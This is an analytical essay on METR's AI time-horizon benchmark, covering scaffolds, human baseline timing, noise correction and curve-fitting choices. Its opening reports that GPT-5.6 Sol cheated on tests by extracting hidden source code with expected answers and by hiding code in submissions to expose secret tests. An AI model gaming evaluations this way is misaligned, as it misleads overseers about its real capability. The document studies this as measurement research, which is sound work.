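In the spring of 2025 this made little difference to the results. By June 2026 it could decide them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

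| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 131 days per doubling, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 20 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure can be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

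METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This was probably sensible, but it means the time horizon estimate added little to what METR already believed.

The rule also affects the doubling time if newer models cheat more than older ones. Counting cheating as failure would then lower the newest horizons and make progress look slower than counting it as success would. METR believes the amount of cheating depends on the wording of the task and the instructions in the scaffold, as well as on the model. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to reward-hack.

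### Scaffolds, token budgets and evaluation software

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as on the model. Kwa and colleagues used a basic scaffold for most models but a more elaborate one for o1, which had trouble using tools. They spent two to three engineer-weeks each on getting good results from o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much less on the other models. They found that such work can make a very large difference, so they describe their results as a reasonable lower bound.

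Many people suspected that models would perform better in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, than in METR's simple scaffolds. METR (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 normally ran in ReAct, a scaffold in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. GPT-5 normally ran in Triframe, in which the model proposes several actions and rates them before carrying one out.

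Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly improved on METR's scaffold. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex in only 14.5%. One likely reason is that people usually supervise these products as they work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, even though there was no user to reply.

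METR also checked whether Claude Code needed a larger token budget, the limit on how much text a model can process and write during a run. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon. In the original paper, most models' success rates also levelled off well before they reached their limits. But more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would, leaving plenty of room to spend more on methods such as making several attempts and choosing the best.

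METR changed its evaluation software as well, from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effect of the software from that of the enlarged suite, METR compared results for five models on the original 170 tasks:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
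| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly more. The other differences could be due to chance. On the enlarged suite, the three models that METR ran in both systems had nearly identical horizons in each. For o3, they were 116 and 119 minutes.

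The effect on the doubling time is also small. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubles 5.0 times in Vivaria and 5.5 times in Inspect, so a line through those two points has a doubling time about 10% shorter in Inspect. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4o's lower score in Inspect.

### "Against the METR graph"

Some critics think these problems, taken together, are more serious than METR admits. In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer in 2026, Nathan Witkin argues that no one can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart.

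Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. No model in the original paper passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result because those tasks are closest to real work. That is a fair complaint about how people read the horizons. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer, so messiness explains only part of the low scores. Success rates had also been rising as fast in the messier half as in the less messy half.

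Witkin also suspects that models have seen many of the answers. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. If newer models have memorised more of the answers, the measured doubling time is too short. Most horizons barely changed when METR left out the tasks it had published itself, but models may still have found answers to other tasks elsewhere on the internet.

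The most serious objections concern the human times. METR recruited the people it timed, called baseliners, mainly through its staff's professional networks, and had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid baseliners by the hour, which rewards slow work, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than baseliners at fixing problems in METR's code. Witkin concludes that the human times are too long, which makes the horizons too long as well.

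METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. But other features of the method make them too short. METR ignores failed attempts, and when ErnestScribbler took them into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. According to Kwa and colleagues, the pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks, because they could earn more by moving on to other tasks.

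Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. But when ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%, far less than Witkin expected. This analysis doesn't correct for a bias that all the baseliners share, but such a bias would have little effect on the doubling time if it were the same for short and long tasks.

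Witkin doubts that specialists' speed advantage over baseliners is the same at every task length. A specialist can't be much faster at a task that takes two seconds, but might finish a long task in a fraction of the time. Correcting for this would shorten recent horizons more than early ones and lengthen the doubling time. To estimate how much, we can draw a line from GPT-2's horizon of two seconds to o3's of 110 minutes, which gives a doubling time of about 193 days. If specialists were five times faster on the long tasks and no faster on the short ones, the doubling time would be about 241 days. If they were 18 times faster on the long tasks, it would be about 300 days.

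Those figures are probably too pessimistic, because METR's engineers were working on code they already knew, while the tasks in the suite need little prior knowledge. Even in the worst case, horizons would have doubled more than seven times in six years. One reader replied to Witkin that the chart clearly contains some information, and that critics should make testable predictions about how far the trend will hold elsewhere. METR or anyone else could test Witkin's prediction that other baseliners with different incentives would be faster.

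## Timing the human experts

METR measures AI time horizons by how long tasks take people, so errors in the human times carry over to the horizons. Witkin argues that all of these times are too long. That would greatly affect what a horizon means, but it would distort the doubling time only if METR misjudged long tasks by a different factor from short ones. METR also has the least timing data on long tasks.

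### How METR times a task

For HCAST, METR hires contractors from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues write that the contractors work in the same software environment as the agents, and that METR records their screens and voices to guard against cheating. METR discards attempts in which a contractor used a forbidden AI tool. It asks contractors to work as fast as they can, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. It pays for up to eight hours on a task.

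METR takes the geometric mean of n successful times, which is the nth root of their product. If three people need one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. Baseliners' times roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which people who take twice the typical time are about as common as people who take half of it. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the ordinary average does. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

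This procedure adds seconds or tens of seconds to each timing, which is too much for the SWAA tasks, some of which take less than two seconds. METR employees did these tasks in a purpose-built web app instead. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Three or four people did each task.

RE-Bench gives people a fixed eight hours and measures how well they score. The pass mark is the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. They could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than an unaided person would reach in that time.

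Kwa and colleagues also watched 50 recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of it looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to forward a network port.

### Tasks without a valid timing

In the original suite, 21 tasks had no successful human attempt under proper conditions, so METR estimated their times from quality-assurance runs, in which someone had done the task less formally, and from the times of similar tasks. The enlarged suite of January 2026, TH1.1, relies on estimates much more. Nguyen and Fithian report that expert estimates replace missing or invalid timings for 29% of its 228 tasks, or about 66.

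The gap is widest among the longest tasks. METR says it had human timings for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, but has them for only five of the 31 in TH1.1. It also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks in the same update.

Long tasks are expensive to time, and people often fail them. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original paper, 286 succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 on SWAA. The success rate on the longer tasks was often below 50%. Since METR pays for eight hours at most, experts have little reason to finish a task that takes 20 hours.

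### How far off a single time can be

In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry measured how much the times vary by taking tasks that several people had completed and treating each person's time as the true length multiplied by a random error. About 80% of single attempts came within a factor of three of the true length, so a person would usually take between 40 minutes and six hours on a task whose true length is two hours.

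Taking the geometric mean of three attempts reduces the standard deviation of Barry's error from 0.78 to 0.45 in natural logarithms. About 80% of such averages should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true value.

Estimates are worse. METR had estimated how long some tasks would take before anyone was timed on them, and Barry compared these estimates with the later timings. About 80% were within a factor of four. The comparison could only include tasks that somebody completed, and METR's estimates may be further off for tasks that nobody has managed.

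Independent errors largely cancel over a whole suite of tasks, though errors this large would ruin a measurement based on only a few. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's time by a random factor drawn from the real spread of baseliners' times, and repeated this 10,000 times. Kwa later wrote that this noise had minimal effect on the results. They also recalculated the trend using only the fastest time for each task, then only the slowest, and found the results largely robust.

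### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look

Random errors don't cancel at the top of the range. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that truly take four hours and nine that truly take 12, with nothing longer. METR rates a third of each group correctly, a third at three times the true length and a third at one third of it. It then rates 16 tasks at 12 hours or more:

- 10 are really four-hour tasks rated at 12 hours.
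- Three are 12-hour tasks rated correctly.
- Three are 12-hour tasks rated at 36 hours.

The time estimates were as likely to be too low as too high, but 13 of the 16 longest estimates were too high. An agent that can do four-hour tasks would pass many of those 16 tasks, so METR would overestimate its time horizon.

Barry tried two ways of estimating the size of this effect. The simpler one was to cap all task lengths at eight hours, since Barry was fairly confident that several tasks really take at least that long. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%, which is less than a quarter of a doubling, and older models' fell by less. Shortening tasks would lower the horizons even if the original lengths were right, so the fall shows only how much the horizons depend on the extreme values. Some models' horizons stayed above eight hours, which means they passed more than half of the longest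 tasks, so a few wildly overestimated tasks don't explain their results.

The other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds noise to the data to work out what removing it would do. Let λ be the amount of extra noise, where λ = 1 adds as much variance as the task lengths already contain. For each of several values of λ, Barry created 200 noisier versions of the data, calculated an agent's horizon in each, and fitted the curve

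H(λ) = H(0)·exp(k·λ)

Noise-free data would correspond to λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is H(0)·exp(−k). The correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry repeated the correction with three other curves for success against task length and got horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

The agreement between curves is reassuring, but they all extrapolate from data with extra noise to data with none. Even at λ = 1, which Barry could simulate directly, the change in Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. Barry guesses that correcting for noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

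Noise biases the 80% horizon in the opposite direction, making it too short. If METR records a five-hour task as taking one hour, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a much easier task. Barry thinks 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer, with similar uncertainty.

The correction to the 50% horizon made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, so noise steepens the end of the trend. On a line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% would lengthen the doubling time by about 9%.

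### When an error changes the doubling time

Now suppose that the errors are systematic, and that METR records a task that truly takes time t as taking

m = c·t^γ

If γ = 1, METR gets every task wrong by the same factor c. If γ is above 1, it overstates long tasks relative to short ones. An agent with a true horizon of H passes half the tasks of true length H. METR has recorded those tasks as taking c·H^γ, so that is the horizon it measures, and

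log₂(measured horizon) = log₂ c + γ·log₂ H

If the true doubling time is T days, log₂ H rises by 1/T a day and log₂ of the measured horizon rises by γ/T a day. The measured doubling time is therefore T/γ, and the constant c again has no effect on it.

How far γ is from 1 depends on the range over which the error builds up. Suppose METR times short tasks correctly but gets the longest ones wrong by a factor of two. The table uses the horizons METR published in January 2026 to show how this error would change lines drawn from three earlier models to Claude Opus 4.5.

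| Line to Opus 4.5 from | Doublings measured | Doubling time measured | If long tasks are overstated twofold | If long tasks are understated twofold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 13.2 | 187 days | 202 days | 174 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6.5 | 151 days | 179 days | 131 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 2.4 | 113 days | 193 days | 80 days |

These lines use only two models each, so they differ somewhat from METR's fitted doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. A twofold overstatement adds one false doubling. One false doubling among 13 hardly affects the long-run trend, and Kwa defends that trend with the same argument, noting that METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But the horizon doubled fewer than three times in 2025, so if one of those doublings was false, it grew that year at about its long-run pace.

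According to Kwa's note for METR, Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. METR could be overestimating or underestimating the speedup.

Only a larger error could explain away all the acceleration since GPT-4. The horizon doubled about every 222 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and for that pace to have continued, METR would have to be overstating Opus 4.5's horizon about fourfold. By Barry's figures, one estimate in five is too high or too low by at least that factor, but a fourfold overstatement shared by the long tasks in general is much less likely.

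Kwa and colleagues came across a real case of a length-dependent error when they tried their method on SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark comes with estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. They had contractors attempt six of the problems:

| Estimated time | Typical estimate | Contractors' average time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
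| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

The longer problems took four times as long as the short ones according to the contractors' times, but 31 times as long according to the estimates. That makes γ about 2.5, so the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified should be about 40% of the true figure. Kwa and colleagues measured about 70 days on it, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. Dividing 143 by 2.5 gives 57 days, which is close to the measured 70 considering that the calculation rests on six problems.

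The individual horizons also fit this explanation. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, whereas o1's horizons were 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. The estimates had shortened the weak models' horizons and left the strong models' horizons roughly unchanged.

METR's own suite may have a milder error in the opposite direction. Five minutes spent reading instructions would double the recorded length of a task with five minutes of actual work but add only 1% to an eight-hour one. GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes would then be overstated by a larger percentage than Opus 4.5's, and progress since 2023 would be faster than METR reports. It is debatable whether this is an error, since a newcomer does have to read the instructions.

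### Failed attempts and stronger baseliners

METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. Many baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. But leaving out failures overrepresents fast people. Suppose half of all baseliners need four hours for a task, the other half need 12, and everyone stops after eight hours. METR counts only the first group and rates the task at four hours, though the geometric mean for everyone would be about seven.

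This happens most on long tasks, where people fail most. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that METR may be underestimating the lengths of these tasks and, as a result, the pace of AI progress. Noise has the opposite effect, making the longest tasks look too long, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

One remedy is survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that would treat a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%, which would hardly affect the trend. Even if the horizons of all the early models rose by 28% and those of all the recent ones by 47%, the difference would be only a fifth of a doubling.

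An earlier reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, lacked the raw data, so it treated the human times as exact, as METR does, and says this could be a serious problem. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including uncertainty about the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because the choice of tasks already makes them so wide. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add, so a 14% increase implies that uncertainty about human times alone would produce intervals a little over half as wide as METR's.

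ErnestScribbler could not test whether harder tasks had stronger baseliners. This bias might matter more, since METR does try to match baseliners to suitable tasks. If the people who complete the longest tasks are twice as fast as those who complete the short ones, the doubling time since GPT-4 falls from 151 days to 131 (last column of the table above). Testing for the bias would require comparing how the same people did on different tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

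The failures can also serve as a benchmark for AI. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than METR's baseliners did. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. It grows faster because people's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, so a small rise in a model's success rates greatly increases the task length at which the two are equal.

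These data are a poor basis for comparing AI with people's actual reliability, though the idea is reasonable. Kwa and colleagues calculated the baseliners' horizon in the same way as for AI and got about 1.5 hours, whereas one might expect about eight, since METR paid them for up to eight hours. Kwa and colleagues consider the result artificially low because METR was trying to collect successful timings and its pay scheme encouraged people to abandon slow tasks. The 1.9-month figure therefore depends heavily on when baseliners found it worthwhile to give up.

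### Whose time METR measures

How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the times. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. But baseliners are also new to every task, and the comparison with the maintainers of METR's own code gives some idea of how much that slows them down.

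The jobs were real ones from the code that METR uses to calculate time horizons. Contractors attempted four that maintainers had also done:

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Score for contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in the bootstrap | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.25 |
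| Do one half of a two-part request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes | 0.75 |

AI models' results on these jobs matched the contractors' times, which supports comparing a time horizon with a newcomer's work. The match may be partly luck, because the contractors and the models struggled with different things. Contractors often didn't know the tools and had to find out that DVC is a program for managing data. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

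Kwa and colleagues describe the contractors as 5 to 18 times slower, but the extra time was similar in all four cases, between 64 and 93 minutes, and the ratio was lowest for the longest job. This looks more like a fixed delay of a little over an hour for getting to know the code than a multiplier.

The two readings imply very different maintainer times for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. If being a newcomer multiplies the time a task takes by 5 to 18, a maintainer would need between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours for the same work. If it adds about 80 minutes, a maintainer would need nearly 11 hours.

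The doubling time would differ as well, unless newcomers took a constant multiple of maintainers' time. If they instead took a fixed 80 minutes longer on every task, a rise in the horizon from 90 minutes to 12 hours of a newcomer's time would be a rise from 10 minutes to nearly 11 hours of a maintainer's. That is six doublings instead of three, so progress measured in maintainers' time would be twice as fast. Witkin, by contrast, expects specialists' advantage to grow with the length of the task.

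Four jobs can't settle this, especially as none took a maintainer more than 20 minutes. Knowing the code may save days on a project that lasts a month. The tasks in METR's suite need little background, so newcomers should lose less time on them under either reading. METR would have to time maintainers and newcomers on the same jobs of a day or more to find out how that lost time changes with the length of the job. The one long job in this comparison took a maintainer almost four hours, and there is no contractor's time for it.

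## Fitting success against task length

Once METR has a human time for every task, it can fit a success curve to each agent's passes and failures. Few tasks lie near any one agent's horizon, so the fit also relies on results from much shorter and much longer tasks, and the curve's assumed shape determines how much those results affect the estimated horizon. The assumed shape matters most for the strongest agents, because the suite has few tasks longer than their horizons and none over 30 hours.

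### The formula and an example

Kwa and colleagues predict an agent's chance of success on a task with this formula:

success = σ(β(log h − log t))

- t is the task's human time.
- h is the agent's 50% horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how fast the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

If t equals h, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 50%. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent.

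Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. With logarithms to base 2, log h − log t is the number of doublings between the task's length t and the horizon h. A 30-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(−1.2), or 23%.

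Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

q-horizon = h · 2^(−L/β), where L = ln(q/(1 − q))

For q = 80%, the odds are four to one, so L = ln 4 = 1.39. The 80% horizon is then 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, at about 24 minutes.

The value of β depends on the base of the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, as in the example, but Barry's March 2026 note for METR uses natural logarithms and writes the q-horizon as h·(1/q − 1)^(1/β). The same curve then has a β of 0.6/ln 2, or 0.87. Putting 0.6 into Barry's formula gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes instead of the correct 24.

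The ratio between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope β. The ratios of four to six in the original paper correspond to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69 per doubling of task length.

To fit the curve, METR looks for the h and β that make the agent's results most likely. They maximise this sum over all tasks:

Σ w·(S·ln p + (1 − S)·ln(1 − p))

Here S is the share of attempts the agent passed, p is the success rate the curve predicts, and w is the task's family weight, 1/√n. Barry found that leaving out the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

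The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. As Kwa points out in the January 2026 note for METR, an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall because the agent got better at hard tasks. Suppose an agent improves from 23% to 50% on eight-hour tasks and still passes 77% of 30-minute tasks. A curve through the two new points has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.3. The 80% horizon drops from 24 minutes to under 20, even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything.

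METR originally calculated the 80% horizon as a robustness check, and Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for it. But the suite has too few tasks to estimate many more parameters. METR also wanted a method that was easy to understand and fast to run, since reproducing the results takes about 300,000 fits, most of them for the bootstrap.

### What a 50% success rate hides

The formula gives an agent a 50% chance of success on any task whose length equals its horizon. If that were true, six independent attempts at such a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Yet in METR's data, GPT-5 always passed or always failed about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one agent at one task were all passes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and the logistic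 curve gave the right chance for each task.

The curve mainly shows what share of tasks of a given length an agent can do, and is a less reliable guide to how often it will succeed at any one of them. If GPT-5 fails a two-hour task, a user shouldn't expect it to have an even chance of succeeding on a second try at the same task.

This also changes what β means. Suppose tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and an agent passes every task below a certain difficulty and fails every harder one. Its success rate will still decline gradually with task length, and METR will fit a moderate slope. A shallow slope can therefore mean that the time humans take is a poor guide to difficulty, even if the agent is perfectly consistent. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR neglects this variation and overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, but that the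 error hardly affects the trend.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, it predicts one failure in about 300 attempts at one-minute tasks. Real agents fail easy tasks more often than that, and each such failure has a large effect on the fit because it counts eight times as much, in the sum that METR maximises, as a failure on a task where the curve predicted a 50% chance of success.

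A flatter curve gives these failures a higher probability. With a slope of 0.4, the same agent would fail one in 45 of its attempts at one-minute tasks. But a flatter curve also falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon. Results on long tasks would normally prevent this, but the suite has too few long tasks to do so for the strongest agents.

Barry tested the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, from about 70 minutes to more than two hours. These horizons imply that the slope rose from about 0.4 to about 0.65 per doubling of task length. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6's was closest to the upper end of the suite's task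 lengths.

A few careless mistakes on tasks that take seconds or minutes can add three hours to a horizon. These mistakes seem to count too much, since they are almost no evidence of whether the agent can do a day's work.

### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also flattened the curves by accident. Statisticians often subtract a penalty for large parameters when they fit a curve, so that it doesn't follow the noise in the data too closely. This is called regularisation. METR's code maximised

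C × (the sum above) − β²

with C set to 10. The penalty favoured small slopes, and so made every curve slightly too shallow. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The mistake lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. A flattened curve still has to match the agent's overall success rate, so it roughly pivots around a point near the middle of the tasks. Suppose the pivot is at one hour, where a strong agent passes 80% of tasks and a weak one 20%, and the penalty reduces both slopes from 0.6 to 0.5:

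| Agent | 50% horizon with slope 0.6 | 50% horizon with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (80% at one hour) | 5.0 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Weak (20% at one hour) | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |

If the strong agent's curve is flatter, it falls from 80% to 50% at a longer task length. The weak agent's curve is already below 50% at one hour, so flattening it moves the 50% crossing towards shorter tasks.

Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The correction affected earlier models' 80% horizons more than their 50% horizons, because the penalty had generally made the 80% horizons too short.

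The penalty raised the newest horizons most, so it also made the trend look too steep. A 20% fall in a horizon is about a third of a doubling. The line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 covers about seven and a half doublings, so a fall of that size at the newer end lengthens the doubling time by about 4%.

Kwa and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in the original paper. They tried different amounts of regularisation, with and without the family weights, and found that the trend was not sensitive to either. But the best model they tested had a horizon of 110 minutes, well within the range of task lengths in the suite. The amount of regularisation had a larger effect once models could do most of the tasks.

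### Do agents have a half-life?

METR chose the logistic curve as a convenient description and has no theory of why agents fail long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed one. Suppose a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate declines exponentially:

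success = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

This curve has no slope to estimate, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of seven months, agents would therefore reach a given task length at 99% reliability about four years after reaching it at 50%.

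The theory also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace. If developers halve the failure rate per minute every seven months, the horizon at any success rate doubles every seven months.

Ord judged by eye that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter fewer. The exponential didn't fit the human baseliners, who succeeded half the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord says the exponential predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so it should predict 0.4%, a worse fit than Ord reports. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the poor fit may come from combining data from people of different ability, since the strongest complete most of the long tasks that get done.

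In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use for failure rates that change over time:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k = 1, this is Ord's original curve. If k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, generally around 0.6, and changed little as models improved. For people, k was 0.37.

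The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes.

| | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 30 minutes | 77% | 84% | 74% |
| Success at 8 hours | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 24 minutes | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 36 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves are close together wherever METR has much data, and Hamilton found that the logistic fits only slightly better. But the two curves give very different horizons at high reliability. Ord reports that on METR's data the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with the logistic, and concludes that nobody knows the true figure. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

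A k below 1 doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average failure rate across tasks will fall over time even if the rate is constant within each task. This happens because the long tasks that an agent passes are mostly the less risky ones.

The results of repeated attempts are a bigger problem for the simplest form of the half-life theory. If agents failed at random moments, and at the same rate on all tasks, they would often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. GPT-5 usually passed a given task every time or failed it every time. So success depends mostly on whether a task contains something the agent can't do. Longer tasks are more likely to contain such an obstacle, so success would still fall with length, but trying again wouldn't help much.

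### How much the shape of the curve matters

Barry fitted METR's data with about a dozen different curves and methods, most of which give less influence to occasional failures on easy tasks:

- One shared slope for all AI models, with a separate horizon for each.
- A reliability ceiling, which multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even trivial tasks have some chance of failure. Barry based this on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. One version also allowed for the similarity between repeated attempts at a task.
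- A Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(x)/π, which approaches 100% much more slowly. At x = 5 it leaves a 6% chance of failure, compared with 0.7% for the logistic function.
- Hamilton's Weibull curve.
- Logistic and Cauchy curves fitted by least squares, which makes a very surprising failure count for less.
- Methods that assume no particular formula. A monotone spline joins smooth pieces into a curve that never rises. Isotonic regression also requires only that success never rises with task length. Local regression (LOESS) and a rolling average use tasks of similar length.

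For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most other models' horizons varied less. The alternative methods generally lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and often raised their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. These differences are well within METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

The table shows approximate horizons for Opus 4.6 from four of the curves, before correcting for noise in the human times. We calculated them from the noise-corrected horizons and percentage changes that Barry published.

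| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope (METR's method) | 12.0 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic with a reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

The shared slope makes the most difference. The two horizons it produces imply a slope of about 0.58 per doubling, steeper than the 0.41 that METR's method gives for Opus 4.6 alone.

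Barry used cross-validation to see which curve predicts best. For each AI model, Barry left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. Barry left out whole families because tasks within a family are so similar. The shared slope did best on both measures of error. Barry had first tried pulling the individual slopes towards their average, and found that predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger.

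So the differences between the fitted slopes seem to be mostly noise, and the shared slope's 8.4 hours is probably a better estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon than the published 12. A shared slope rules out any real difference in how quickly agents' success declines as tasks get longer, but METR has too few tasks to measure such differences well enough to improve its predictions.

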